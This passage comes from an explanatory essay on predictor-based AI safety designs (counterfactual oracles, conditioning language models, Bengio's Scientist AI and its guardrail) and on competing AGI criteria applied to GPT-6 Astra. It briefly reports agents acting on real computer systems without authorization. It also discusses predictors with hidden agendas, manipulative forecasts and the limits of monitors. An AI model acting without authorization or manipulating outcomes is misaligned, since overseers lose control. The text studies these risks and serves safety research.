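where o is the answer, F is the outcome, S is a score for accuracy, and I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise. A manipulative answer can't increase the reward, because people read only the answers for which the reward is already fixed at zero. The best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody read the forecast. For the bank, this would be the probability of a run without any forecast in the newspaper.

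Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the forecast was public, a company's profit was 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 percent of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6 without a forecast, the trained network predicted 6, and the company then earned 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. A public forecast of 10.5 would have been correct. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for public ones.

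The oracle's safety therefore makes it less useful. *Contest*, a call for good questions to ask such an oracle, notes that the answer describes a world we don't live in. That may be good enough for next month's weather, which the forecast barely affects, but an investor wants to know the company's actual profit.

The oracle's hidden answers also have to be checked automatically. If doctors ask whether a treatment works, somebody has to try the treatment even when nobody has seen the answer. If only 1 percent of answers stay hidden, the oracle can learn from only 100 of 10,000 questions. When an answer is hidden, people must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might then base its forecast on the effects of the second's answer.

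Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a short list of safe answers. A 5-bit output allows 32 possible answers. Two such oracles could together produce 1,024 pairs of answers, but a pair might be dangerous even if each answer is safe alone.

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that without these precautions, an ordinary predictor is unlikely to ignore its own influence, and that we don't know how to make it more likely to. A system trained only on past events gets the same score whether it ignores its influence or would exploit it later, since its forecasts cannot affect the past. The difference might appear only after people start to use it. According to the post, some forms of counterfactual oracle are much safer, but the forms we know how to build are less safe than others we don't know how to build.

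### Conditioning a language model

If language models can already serve as predictors, building an oracle from scratch may be unnecessary. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) suggests treating a language model as a system that predicts what a set of cameras will show, where the "cameras" are the processes that collect text from the internet. A prompt then works as a condition, and the model predicts what other text probably exists given that the prompt does. For example, a user might supply the opening of a research project and ask for the report that its researchers published a year later.

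The paper assumes that each of a model's outputs is its best available prediction. Such a model would not turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its later forecasts, because it does not choose one answer to make the next one easier to predict. Hubinger and colleagues consider it plausible that language models work this way, but they also list other things a language model could be, including a collection of simple rules and a deceptive agent that seeks power.

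A user can condition the model only on observations, not on the facts behind them. If thieves put a picture of a diamond in front of a security camera, a correct prediction of the camera's image would still show the diamond. A plan that produces the most smiling faces on camera may produce people who only look happy. Hubinger and colleagues therefore don't recommend using such a model to choose plans directly.

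They are especially worried that the model might predict the output of another AI system, perhaps a dangerous one. Suppose a user asks for a brilliant paper solving a safety problem. To use invented numbers, the model might predict that people will write 95 percent of papers on the subject and AI systems the other 5 percent. If one human paper in 1,000 is brilliant, compared with one AI paper in 10, the probability that an AI wrote the requested paper is about 84 percent. Asking for better work makes an AI author more likely. If that AI has harmful goals, an accurate prediction of its paper could contain harmful advice.

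Careful prompts can reduce this risk by specifying a trustworthy human author or an earlier date. But the user must know what the model will infer from the prompt, and a claimed author or date is just text that could be false. Hubinger and colleagues still thought this was the safest known way to get slightly superhuman work from models of this kind. Their proposal seems less suitable for work far beyond human ability, because a good predictor would assign a low probability to a human having written it.

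### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, wants to train a predictor that explains what people write instead of imitating it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls the proposed system Scientist AI. Its world model generates theories that could explain the data, and its inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true.

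Suppose several patients have recovered after taking a new drug. One theory is that the drug works, and another is that the illness usually passes by itself. If the world model gives the first theory a probability of 70 percent and the second 30 percent, and the next patient's chance of recovery is 90 percent under the first and 50 percent under the second, the inference machine should answer 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78 percent. The system can also suggest an experiment to distinguish the theories, such as comparing treated and untreated patients. Scientist AI would then have one of the advantages Gwern claimed for agents, the ability to choose useful data, but people would decide whether to run the experiment.

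Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI needs intelligence, ways to affect the world, and goals to be a dangerous agent. Their proposed Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it could only output probabilities, and its training would give it no preference about what happens. They compare it to a classifier that learns to match the frequencies in its data. The classifier would have a preference only if programmers weighted its mistakes unequally, for example by counting mistakes about one class twice as heavily. Scientist AI would also keep no memory between questions, so it could not carry a plan from one to the next.

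A Scientist AI could still acquire a goal by accident. If its training rewarded long-term accuracy, it might receive more reward by making the world more predictable, like Bostrom's oracle. The proposed training therefore uses a fixed set of data and never rewards the system for what happens after it answers. Users could also ask the system to predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer, as with the counterfactual oracle.

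Another danger is that the world model might favour a theory that fits the data but contains a hidden agenda. Like Solomonoff's predictor, the world model penalises complexity, so a theory that needs 10 extra bits to describe such an agenda starts with 1/1,024 of the weight. A small predictive advantage could outweigh this penalty. If the longer theory gave each of 1,000 observations a probability 1 percent higher, its weight would rise by a factor of about 21,000. The argument against this danger therefore depends more on the paper's other claim, that a hidden agenda would make a theory's predictions worse. Bengio and colleagues say this threat needs more research.

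They also admit that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve a goal and having other software carry out the answers. AIXI turns prediction into action in the same way, though only in theory. As a defence, they propose a guardrail, a second copy of Scientist AI that estimates the risk that an answer or action would cause harm and blocks it if that risk is too high. The same guardrail could monitor agents that other companies build.

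*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) objects that a guardrail weaker than the system it monitors cannot reliably block every harmful request. It also questions why anyone would use the untrusted system if the guardrail were equally capable. Even people who want a system that acts, rather than one that only estimates probabilities, could build an agent around the trusted predictor, which Bengio and colleagues suggest as a starting point. The objection therefore applies more strongly to using Scientist AI to monitor other companies' agents than to using it as a component of a new agent.

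### LawZero's safety case

LawZero, a nonprofit led by Bengio, launched in June 2025 to develop safe AI systems (LawZero, 2025). In July 2026 it published a mathematical argument for the safety of the predictor in Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail about how the training would work.

First, software would label the training data so that the predictor can distinguish a claim from a fact. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that says its product is safe. The data would record that the company said this, and the predictor would have to estimate separately whether the product is safe. The predictor could then learn from advertisements, lies and threats without learning to write them.

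Second, the developers would not use the consequences of the predictor's answers to adjust it or to choose between versions of it. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance. Later events could become data for a new training run, but only as further facts for the predictor to explain.

The central result is a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

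The paper groups randomly initialised predictors by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. But if C were a billion, the limit would be 1 and the formula would provide no assurance.

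Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because the serious harms they consider would require many coordinated errors. Suppose a harmful plan could succeed only if the guardrail wrongly approved 20 separate steps. With an independent 1 percent chance of error at each step, the chance of all 20 errors would be 1 in 10⁴⁰. They also expect C to be small because training never rewards the predictor for causing a particular outcome.

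The weak point in this example is the assumption that the predictor's errors are independent. If the data contained nothing about a new kind of poison, the predictor might wrongly approve all 20 steps for the same reason. The safety case compares the predictor with the best conclusions from the available data, and the paper leaves open whether those conclusions would cover every important hazard. It also gives arguments, not measurements, for expecting C and R to be small, and it specifies what the labelling software must do without providing a finished algorithm.

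Most text outside science consists of claims, not confirmed facts, so the predictor might not learn well what makes a claim true in politics or business. Bengio and colleagues reply that the predictor would have to consider that somebody may have made each claim because it is true. They acknowledge that this still has to be tested in experiments, and that part of the network might influence its answers in ways that its written explanations don't reveal.

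The problem of self-fulfilling forecasts remains, but it moves to the scaffold, the separate software that decides what to publish. The predictor estimates what would follow from each possible announcement. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that the scaffold must therefore choose between several self-consistent forecasts. Bengio and colleagues want this choice to follow written rules that outsiders can inspect. In the bank example, somebody would have to write a rule that prefers 10 percent to 90, which is a value judgment, but one made openly.

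LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the argument covers only hidden goals in the predictor itself, not deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents built on top of it. *AI Safety* similarly treats Scientist AI as one component that needs independent checks and operational controls.

### From predictors to agents in practice

Most AI companies have turned language models into agents by adding reinforcement learning and tools, rather than trying to keep prediction separate from action. In 2026 several laboratories disclosed that their agents had acted on real computer systems without authorization.

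The agents in these incidents had been through training that rewarded results, and other software carried out their actions, so the incidents are not evidence that a system trained only to predict would develop goals or try to escape. Bengio and colleagues think that dangerous drives could come either from imitating people or from rewards for results, and the incidents don't show how much each contributed to the agents' behaviour. To separate these causes, researchers could run a model trained only on text and one that had also received reinforcement learning in the same harness, and compare what they did. But the first model might do little harm simply because it was worse at completing tasks.

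The incidents do show that an agent built on a predictor can be dangerous, even if the predictor itself is harmless. They also fit Gwern's economic argument. A customer with a broken program usually wants a repair, not a list of probable repairs, so a company that sells the repair will take customers from one that sells only the list.

A working Scientist AI would be a much more important component of a general agent than a crime forecaster or a weather model, because it could estimate the results of actions in almost any domain. The scaffold would need only a goal and a way to carry out its choices, and builders would have to add less as the predictor improved.

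LawZero says it is now researching agentic extensions of Scientist AI, with the guardrail intended to keep them safe. Each check would take time and would sometimes block a harmless action, so a competitor could gain by weakening or removing the guardrail. This incentive would remain even if someone proved that the predictor had no goals.

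## Criteria for general intelligence and the claim that GPT-6 Astra meets them

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI began releasing a language model called GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the AGI era had begun. He expected people to look back on this period, and perhaps on this model, as the point when AGI was created, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. A few days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with another 400,000 to come, according to Revell (2026) in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Huang had made the same announcement before and had recently called the term effectively meaningless, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’*.

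AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. According to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, a reporter asked Brockman whether this was a formal announcement. He replied that the word no longer had anything to do with OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a mission, or a spiritual concept. The agreement once contained a clause triggered by reaching AGI, but the companies replaced it with fixed dates.

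OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but it does not explain how to measure this. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman praised Alan Turing for replacing the vague question of whether a machine is intelligent with a test it could pass or fail. Researchers have proposed several tests and scales for AGI, and Astra's results differ among them because they use different criteria for progress.

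### Efficiency in acquiring new skills

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can buy skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. For a single task, a simplified version of his formula is

score = S × D / (P + E),

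where S is the skill the system reaches and D is how far the task differs from what it has practised, from 0 to 1. P is the relevant knowledge the system had at the start, and E is the relevant experience it gained while learning.

Suppose two programs become equally good at a new game, with S = 1 and D = 0.5. Both start with 10 units of relevant knowledge, but one needs 40 units of experience and the other needs 490. Their scores are 0.01 and 0.001, so the faster learner counts as ten times as intelligent on this task. If the test requires nothing beyond what worked in training, D and the score are both 0, however well the program performs. The full measure averages over many tasks. Like the Legg–Hutter measure, it relies on the lengths of the shortest possible programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly.

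Chollet therefore designed a practical test, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97 and 98 percent on the private set and between them solved every puzzle. GPT-3 solved none. For the harder ARC-AGI-2, the organisers kept only puzzles that at least two members of the public had solved.

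ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal, build a model that predicts the results of actions, and then plan. Prediction is therefore only part of what the test requires. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs these tests, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By this criterion, a system makes progress when it needs less practice to master unfamiliar tasks, rather than when it sets a record on a familiar one.

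### Levels of performance and breadth

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a grid that separates how well a system performs from how many tasks it covers. They measured performance against adults who have the relevant skill, so a translation program is compared with translators rather than with all adults.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
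|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Early rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Voice assistants such as Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a writing checker | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaZero | None |

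The general column covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. To reach a level in that column, a system has to perform at that level on most of the tasks. The paper suggests that "Competent AGI" comes closest to what people usually mean by AGI.

A model can reach one level on some tasks and a lower level overall. Shane Legg, one of the paper's authors, said in March 2024 that models were then at level 3 but still narrow, according to ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024).

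The grid is hard to apply because Morris and colleagues did not specify the tasks or how many count as "most". For example, a model might reach the 99th percentile on four of ten tasks, the 60th on three and the 20th on three. It would be at least Competent on seven. If "most" means more than half, the model is a Competent AGI, but if it means 80 percent, the model is only Emerging. Getting better at its four strongest tasks would not raise its level, so a model advances in the general column mainly by improving where it is weak.

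### Ten cognitive abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and a large group that includes Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, is more specific. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To decide what this covers, the paper selects ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists developed from decades of human test results. Each ability is worth up to 10 points.

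Each ability has smaller parts. General knowledge, for example, consists of common sense, science, social science, history and culture, worth 2 points each. A model's total is its AGI score, and 100 points would mean it had reached the level of a well-educated adult in every ability.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
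| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The score more than doubled in about two and a half years, but neither model earned any points for storing long-term memories. A new employee remembers on Friday what a colleague explained on Monday, but GPT-5's parameters don't change while people use it, so it can use Monday's explanation only if other software saves the text and gives it back. The paper calls such substitutes "capability contortions" because they can make a model look more general than it is.

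A single total can hide a serious weakness. A model with full marks in nine abilities and none for storing memories would score 90, which sounds close to human level, but Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that it would resemble a brilliant employee with amnesia. They therefore recommend looking at the whole profile as well as the total. The equal weights are also a choice, since the psychological theory doesn't imply that hearing matters exactly as much as mathematics.

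### Ten difficult tasks

In December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's work on preparing for AGI, about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. They agreed on ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight:

1. Follow a new film and explain its plot, characters and jokes.
2. Do much the same for a new novel.
3. Write lively short biographies without inventing facts.
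4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of reliable, bug-free code from a plain-language description.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.
10. Convert any mathematical proof into a form that software can check.

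Tasks 7 to 9 allow little or no human help. Marcus and Brundage chose finished pieces of work that each need many abilities at once, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues divided thinking into separate abilities. Marcus and Brundage's approach makes it harder for a developer to do well by training for a test, but somebody still has to judge whether a book deserves a Pulitzer.

Completing eight of the ten tasks is also harder than it looks. Only seven are possible for people without exceptional talent, so a system must also write a prize-worthy book or screenplay, or make a Nobel-level discovery. Very few humans have done any of these, and probably nobody could do eight of the ten tasks. A system that passed would be remarkably general, but one that failed could still be as general as an ordinary person.

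### The length of tasks

METR measures how long a task an AI agent can complete, counting the time that a skilled person would need and not the time the agent takes. Its 50 percent time horizon is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. To find it, METR gives the agent many tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

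where t is the length of the task, h is the 50 percent horizon and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Huxiu's article on GPT-6 cites a horizon of 12 hours at 50 percent reliability and only 70 minutes at 80 percent. Twelve hours is METR's estimate for an earlier model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, so these figures are probably not measurements of Astra. They still show how much the horizon depends on the reliability required. A curve through both points has a b of about 0.59. On that curve, the agent would complete a 40-hour task about 33 percent of the time but would be 99 percent reliable only on tasks that take a person around 20 seconds. Extending the curve that far is speculative, but an employer who needs work to be right nearly every time would find the 12-hour figure misleading.

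Models have improved a lot by this measure, completing much longer tasks than before. METR estimated a time horizon of about four minutes for GPT-4 and about three and a half hours for GPT-5. But in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, a limit that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached.

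The limit exists because very few of METR's tasks are longer. Suppose the estimate depended on four tasks of 20 hours each, with b still at 0.59. An agent that completed two would have a horizon of 20 hours, or half a working week. Completing one more would raise its success rate to 75 percent and its horizon to about 127 hours, or roughly three working weeks.

Time horizons are also weak evidence of breadth. A long software project requires planning, memory and the ability to recover from mistakes, which are useful in other work too. But an agent could complete month-long programming tasks and still be a poor teacher or negotiator.

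### Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3

The most widely repeated evidence that Astra meets the criteria for general intelligence is its score of 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize tested the model with two harnesses and several settings for how much it should reason before each move.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
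| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, keeps any notes the model writes but discards the rest of its reasoning between requests. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for Astra to preserve its hidden reasoning and compress long conversations, so that it doesn't have to work out the same thing again. Astra did better in the adapter with no extra reasoning than in the standard harness with maximum effort.

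The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises news reports, including its own, that compared Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 percent. The harness can't explain that eightfold improvement because it was the same for both models, so the headline overstates the adapter's effect. Without a score for Sol in the adapter, nobody can tell how much of the remaining 37 points another model would have gained from the same features.

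The adapter score is more relevant to what the whole product can do, while the standard harness is fairer for comparing companies. The adapter is also closer in one respect to the conditions under which people took the test, since people remember what they were thinking a minute ago. The standard harness is like making a player rely on her own notes after every request. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions too. Neither harness tells the model the rules of the games.

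ARC Prize also compared Astra with about 500 members of the public. The baseline for each level was the median number of actions among the people who finished. In the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI learned to finish the games.

Astra's notes partly show how it did this. It invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were, what they did, and which actions to take in which order. In a separate test, where it could also write and run programs, it dealt with a maze full of guards by writing software to find routes, fight, and predict the guards' movements. It then checked its predictions against what happened. One would expect a good general problem-solver to approach an unfamiliar world this way.

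However, the result does not fully satisfy Chollet's measure, because counting actions shows how much experience a player needs within a game but not how much it knew beforehand. Astra had learned from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, probably including a great deal about games. People also bring years of relevant experience, so a fair comparison would need to estimate both sides' prior knowledge, which nobody knows how to do.

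ARC Prize calls Astra meaningful progress toward generalization but does not claim that it is AGI. When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The worlds of ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and goals, as MuZero's games do, and they respond to an action in the same way every time.

### The case for and against Astra

The case for calling Astra AGI rests mainly on this result and the model's breadth. OpenAI describes it analysing scientific data, building and testing websites, and finding faults in software by looking at the screen. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer work, it scored 72.6 percent at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7 percent at about 75 minutes for Sol. If AGI means a machine that can attempt nearly any cognitive task and often do it as well as a professional, there is a good case that Astra qualifies. Some people thought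 much weaker language models already did.

Astra's results are very uneven, however. The AGI Society lists 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. The tests differ in difficulty, so these percentages can't be compared directly, and a low score might still be better than most people's. Still, they show that Astra's mathematical results are a poor guide to its performance elsewhere.

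The AGI Society, which runs a research conference on the subject, also compares Astra with older proposals. In Turing's imitation game, a judge has to tell a machine from a person by conversation, and in the Lovelace Test, a program has to create something that its designers can't explain. The society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for these two tests. In the coffee test, a machine has to enter an unfamiliar home and make a cup of coffee. This requires a body, which the *Levels of AGI* paper deliberately does not require. Nilsson's employment test measures how many ordinary human jobs a machine could do. Nobody has directly tested Astra on many of these proposals.

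The society also distinguishes what a single model can do from what a company's models can do between them. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. An unreleased, more capable model found the proof, and Astra helped put it into a form that software could check. Having one model that finds proofs and another that operates computers doesn't show that either model can do both.

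Marcus thinks Astra fails his test. In Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026), he says it meets only one or two of the ten points, and complains that Huang tried to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat". The points Astra is most likely to meet seem to be converting proofs, given the Navier–Stokes work, and learning new video games, given ARC-AGI-3. Even these are uncertain, because converting one long proof doesn't show that it can convert every proof, and ARC Prize's games are much simpler than most commercial ones. In OpenAI's announcement, a manager at the legal software company Harvey praised Astra's legal work, but a business partner's endorsement doesn't show that the model never invents a case.

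The most serious gap is probably learning from experience. Huxiu points out that Astra abandons the notation it invents for one game and can't build on it in the next. In April, before Astra's release, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis also named continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved problems (Tom's Guide, *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, 2026). GPT-5's lowest results on the Hendrycks score were in similar abilities. If Astra still scored zero for storing memories, its total could not exceed 90. The adapter helps within a game by compressing earlier reasoning, but Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call this a capability contortion.

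Existing evidence does not show that GPT-6 Astra meets the standard in OpenAI's charter, which is to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Huxiu describes a shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. It paid rent late, granted staff leave without checking, and lost $62,000 in four months. This was only one shop and not a test of Astra, and many human shopkeepers also lose money in their first months. A European Central Bank survey found that firms making heavy use of AI were more likely to add staff, which would be surprising if AI already did most valuable work better than people. But firms adopt new technology slowly, so employment figures could lag well behind a model's abilities.

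Huxiu also argues that the dispute itself shows AGI has not arrived, because a model that had crossed the threshold would have ended it. This argument is weak because people who define AGI differently can still disagree about whether a system qualifies, even when they know exactly what it can do.

### Forecasts and results from late 2026

Shane Legg distinguished minimal AGI from full AGI in a December 2025 interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, while full AGI covers everything human minds have achieved, including new scientific theories and symphonies. Legg gave minimal AGI a 50 percent chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after it.

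At the end of 2011, Legg wrote on his blog that his estimate for human-level AGI had a mean of 2028, and in 2024 he repeated that he saw a 50 percent chance of AGI by then. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that he has now raised that probability to 65 percent, after a series of scientific results in November 2026. The change is modest, but Legg had kept to the earlier figure through the releases of GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-5. The new estimate also implies that he does not think Astra is already AGI, since it leaves a 35 percent chance that AGI will not arrive by 2028.

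Hassabis has moved his forecast further. In January 2026 he said AGI was five to ten years away, and in October he expected it in 2028 or 2029. His definition is closer to Legg's full AGI. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, quotes him as requiring physical skill and all human cognitive capabilities, including the ability to produce a theory like general relativity or a new genre of art. Marcus agreed with this definition and the slower forecast that came with it, and wrote that AGI would not arrive this decade. No single person has all these abilities, so Hassabis is comparing a machine with the human species, while Legg's minimal AGI and the Hendrycks score compare it with one person.

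The November results are relevant to this stricter standard. According to Inc. Russia, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November that he had prepared with Claude. The original version had more than 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer. Andrew Sutherland of MIT had completed independent technical checks by 27 November, and the proof passed the main ones. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, had not yet recognised Alpöge's. On 25 November the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page paper on quantum gravity that he had developed with Astra, and other physicists are still debating it.

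If these results hold up, they are extraordinary, but they would not settle whether Astra is AGI. Claude, not Astra, worked on the Riemann hypothesis. A human expert took part in both projects, so neither clearly meets the Marcus–Brundage condition of little or no human involvement. Hassabis had said in January that solving a conjecture is easier than proposing an important new one. The paper on gravity is closer to what he asked for, though its result would first have to hold up in the debate.

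GPT-6 Astra is no longer OpenAI's newest model. Live Science reports that the company abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, but GPT-6.2 Astra was available by December. In *AI #197*, the thezvi newsletter's writer judges GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessors but worse in many practical ways, and still mainly uses a competitor's model. This is one user's impression, but it fits poorly with the expectation that each new model will be better than the last in every respect.

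### Intelligence without a single scale

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, deny that there is such a ladder. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and it is more general the wider the range of goals and environments. But the possible goals and environments are countless, and there is no correct way to weight them. One reasonable formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while an equally reasonable one gives a very different number.

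On the Hendrycks score, for example, GPT-5 gets 57 when all ten abilities count equally. It would get 44 if storing memories counted for 30 points and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70, and 97 if only knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted. Someone choosing an employee, a companion or an examination candidate could defend any of these weightings.

Human abilities tend to come in familiar combinations, so someone who can prove a difficult theorem can almost certainly also count the people in a room. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to have "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman abilities with failures that few people would make. They cite image classifiers that mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to notice. Later experiments found that the classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't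 see, although critics have taken the errors as proof that the classifiers understand nothing. Humans similarly misjudge the lengths of lines in optical illusions, but people don't conclude that humans lack general intelligence.

Neither an odd failure nor a high score therefore shows whether Astra has general intelligence. Language models can do better than the average person on IQ tests. In people, a good IQ score may go with many other abilities, but a machine's abilities need not go together in the same way, so the same score does not imply the same other abilities. This also applies to scores on ARC-AGI-3.

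The argument also creates a problem for Legg's test of minimal AGI. He would test a system on every typical human cognitive task, then have teams of people with full access to it spend months searching for weaknesses. If AI is strange, they would almost certainly find some. A system could be useful in more situations than any human and still fail, just as any human would fail if a team of machines spent months looking for illusions and memory tricks that fool people. The test would work better if the teams had to show that a weakness affects a wide range of ordinary tasks.

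That condition separates minor failures from serious ones. If a model miscounts the letters in a word, its user can make up for that with a simple program, but a model that can't remember what it learned last week has a problem in almost every job that lasts longer than a week. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that a single bizarre mistake proves little, but the lack of continual learning is a broader limitation.

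They recommend abandoning the categories of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence because every intelligence is narrow in some ways and general in others. This seems to go further than their argument requires. In the Hendrycks results, GPT-5 is at least as good as GPT-4 in all ten abilities and better in seven, so it scores higher however the abilities are weighted. A language model likewise outscores a burglary predictor, whatever the weights, on nearly any list of tasks not chosen to favour burglary prediction. The weights matter when each system is better at something, as with Astra and a human. In that case, there may be no fact about which is more intelligent overall.

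### The criteria applied to five systems

The table applies each criterion to PredPol's policing model, a leading weather model (such as Google's), MuZero, GPT-3 and Astra. The entries for the policing, weather and game systems are judgments, since nobody designed these tests for them.

| Criterion | Policing model | Weather model | MuZero | GPT-3 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency in acquiring skills (Chollet) | Acquires no new skills | Needs engineers and more training for new tasks | Learns many games, but with enormous practice | Learns some tasks from a few examples, but solved no ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness |
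| Levels of AGI | Narrow, perhaps Competent | Narrow, probably Superhuman | Narrow, Superhuman in several games | General, Emerging at most | General, at least Emerging and arguably Competent or higher |
| Ten abilities (Hendrycks) | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 | Probably below GPT-4's 27 | Probably above GPT-5's 57, but at most 90 if it can't store memories |
| Ten tasks (Marcus–Brundage) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 or 2, according to Marcus |
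| Time horizon (METR) | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | About 9 seconds | Probably near or above the 16-hour limit |

Neither the policing model nor the weather model is generally intelligent under any of these criteria. The weather model is far better at its task, which gives it a higher performance level in the narrow column of the *Levels of AGI* grid but does not make it more general under any of the criteria.

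MuZero was an advance if systems are judged by how little help they need from people, but it practised on about 20 billion frames of each Atari game, equivalent to more than ten years of continuous play. That makes it a slow learner by Chollet's measure, and the Marcus–Brundage tasks allow only minutes or hours for a new game.

The criteria give more sharply different results for GPT-3. It belongs with the general systems on the *Levels of AGI* grid because it could attempt a great many tasks, even if it did most of them badly. Yet it could not solve any of the puzzles that ordinary people find easy. GPT-3 therefore had a good deal of generality in 2020 if the term means the range of things a system can already do, but very little if it means the ability to cope with something unfamiliar.

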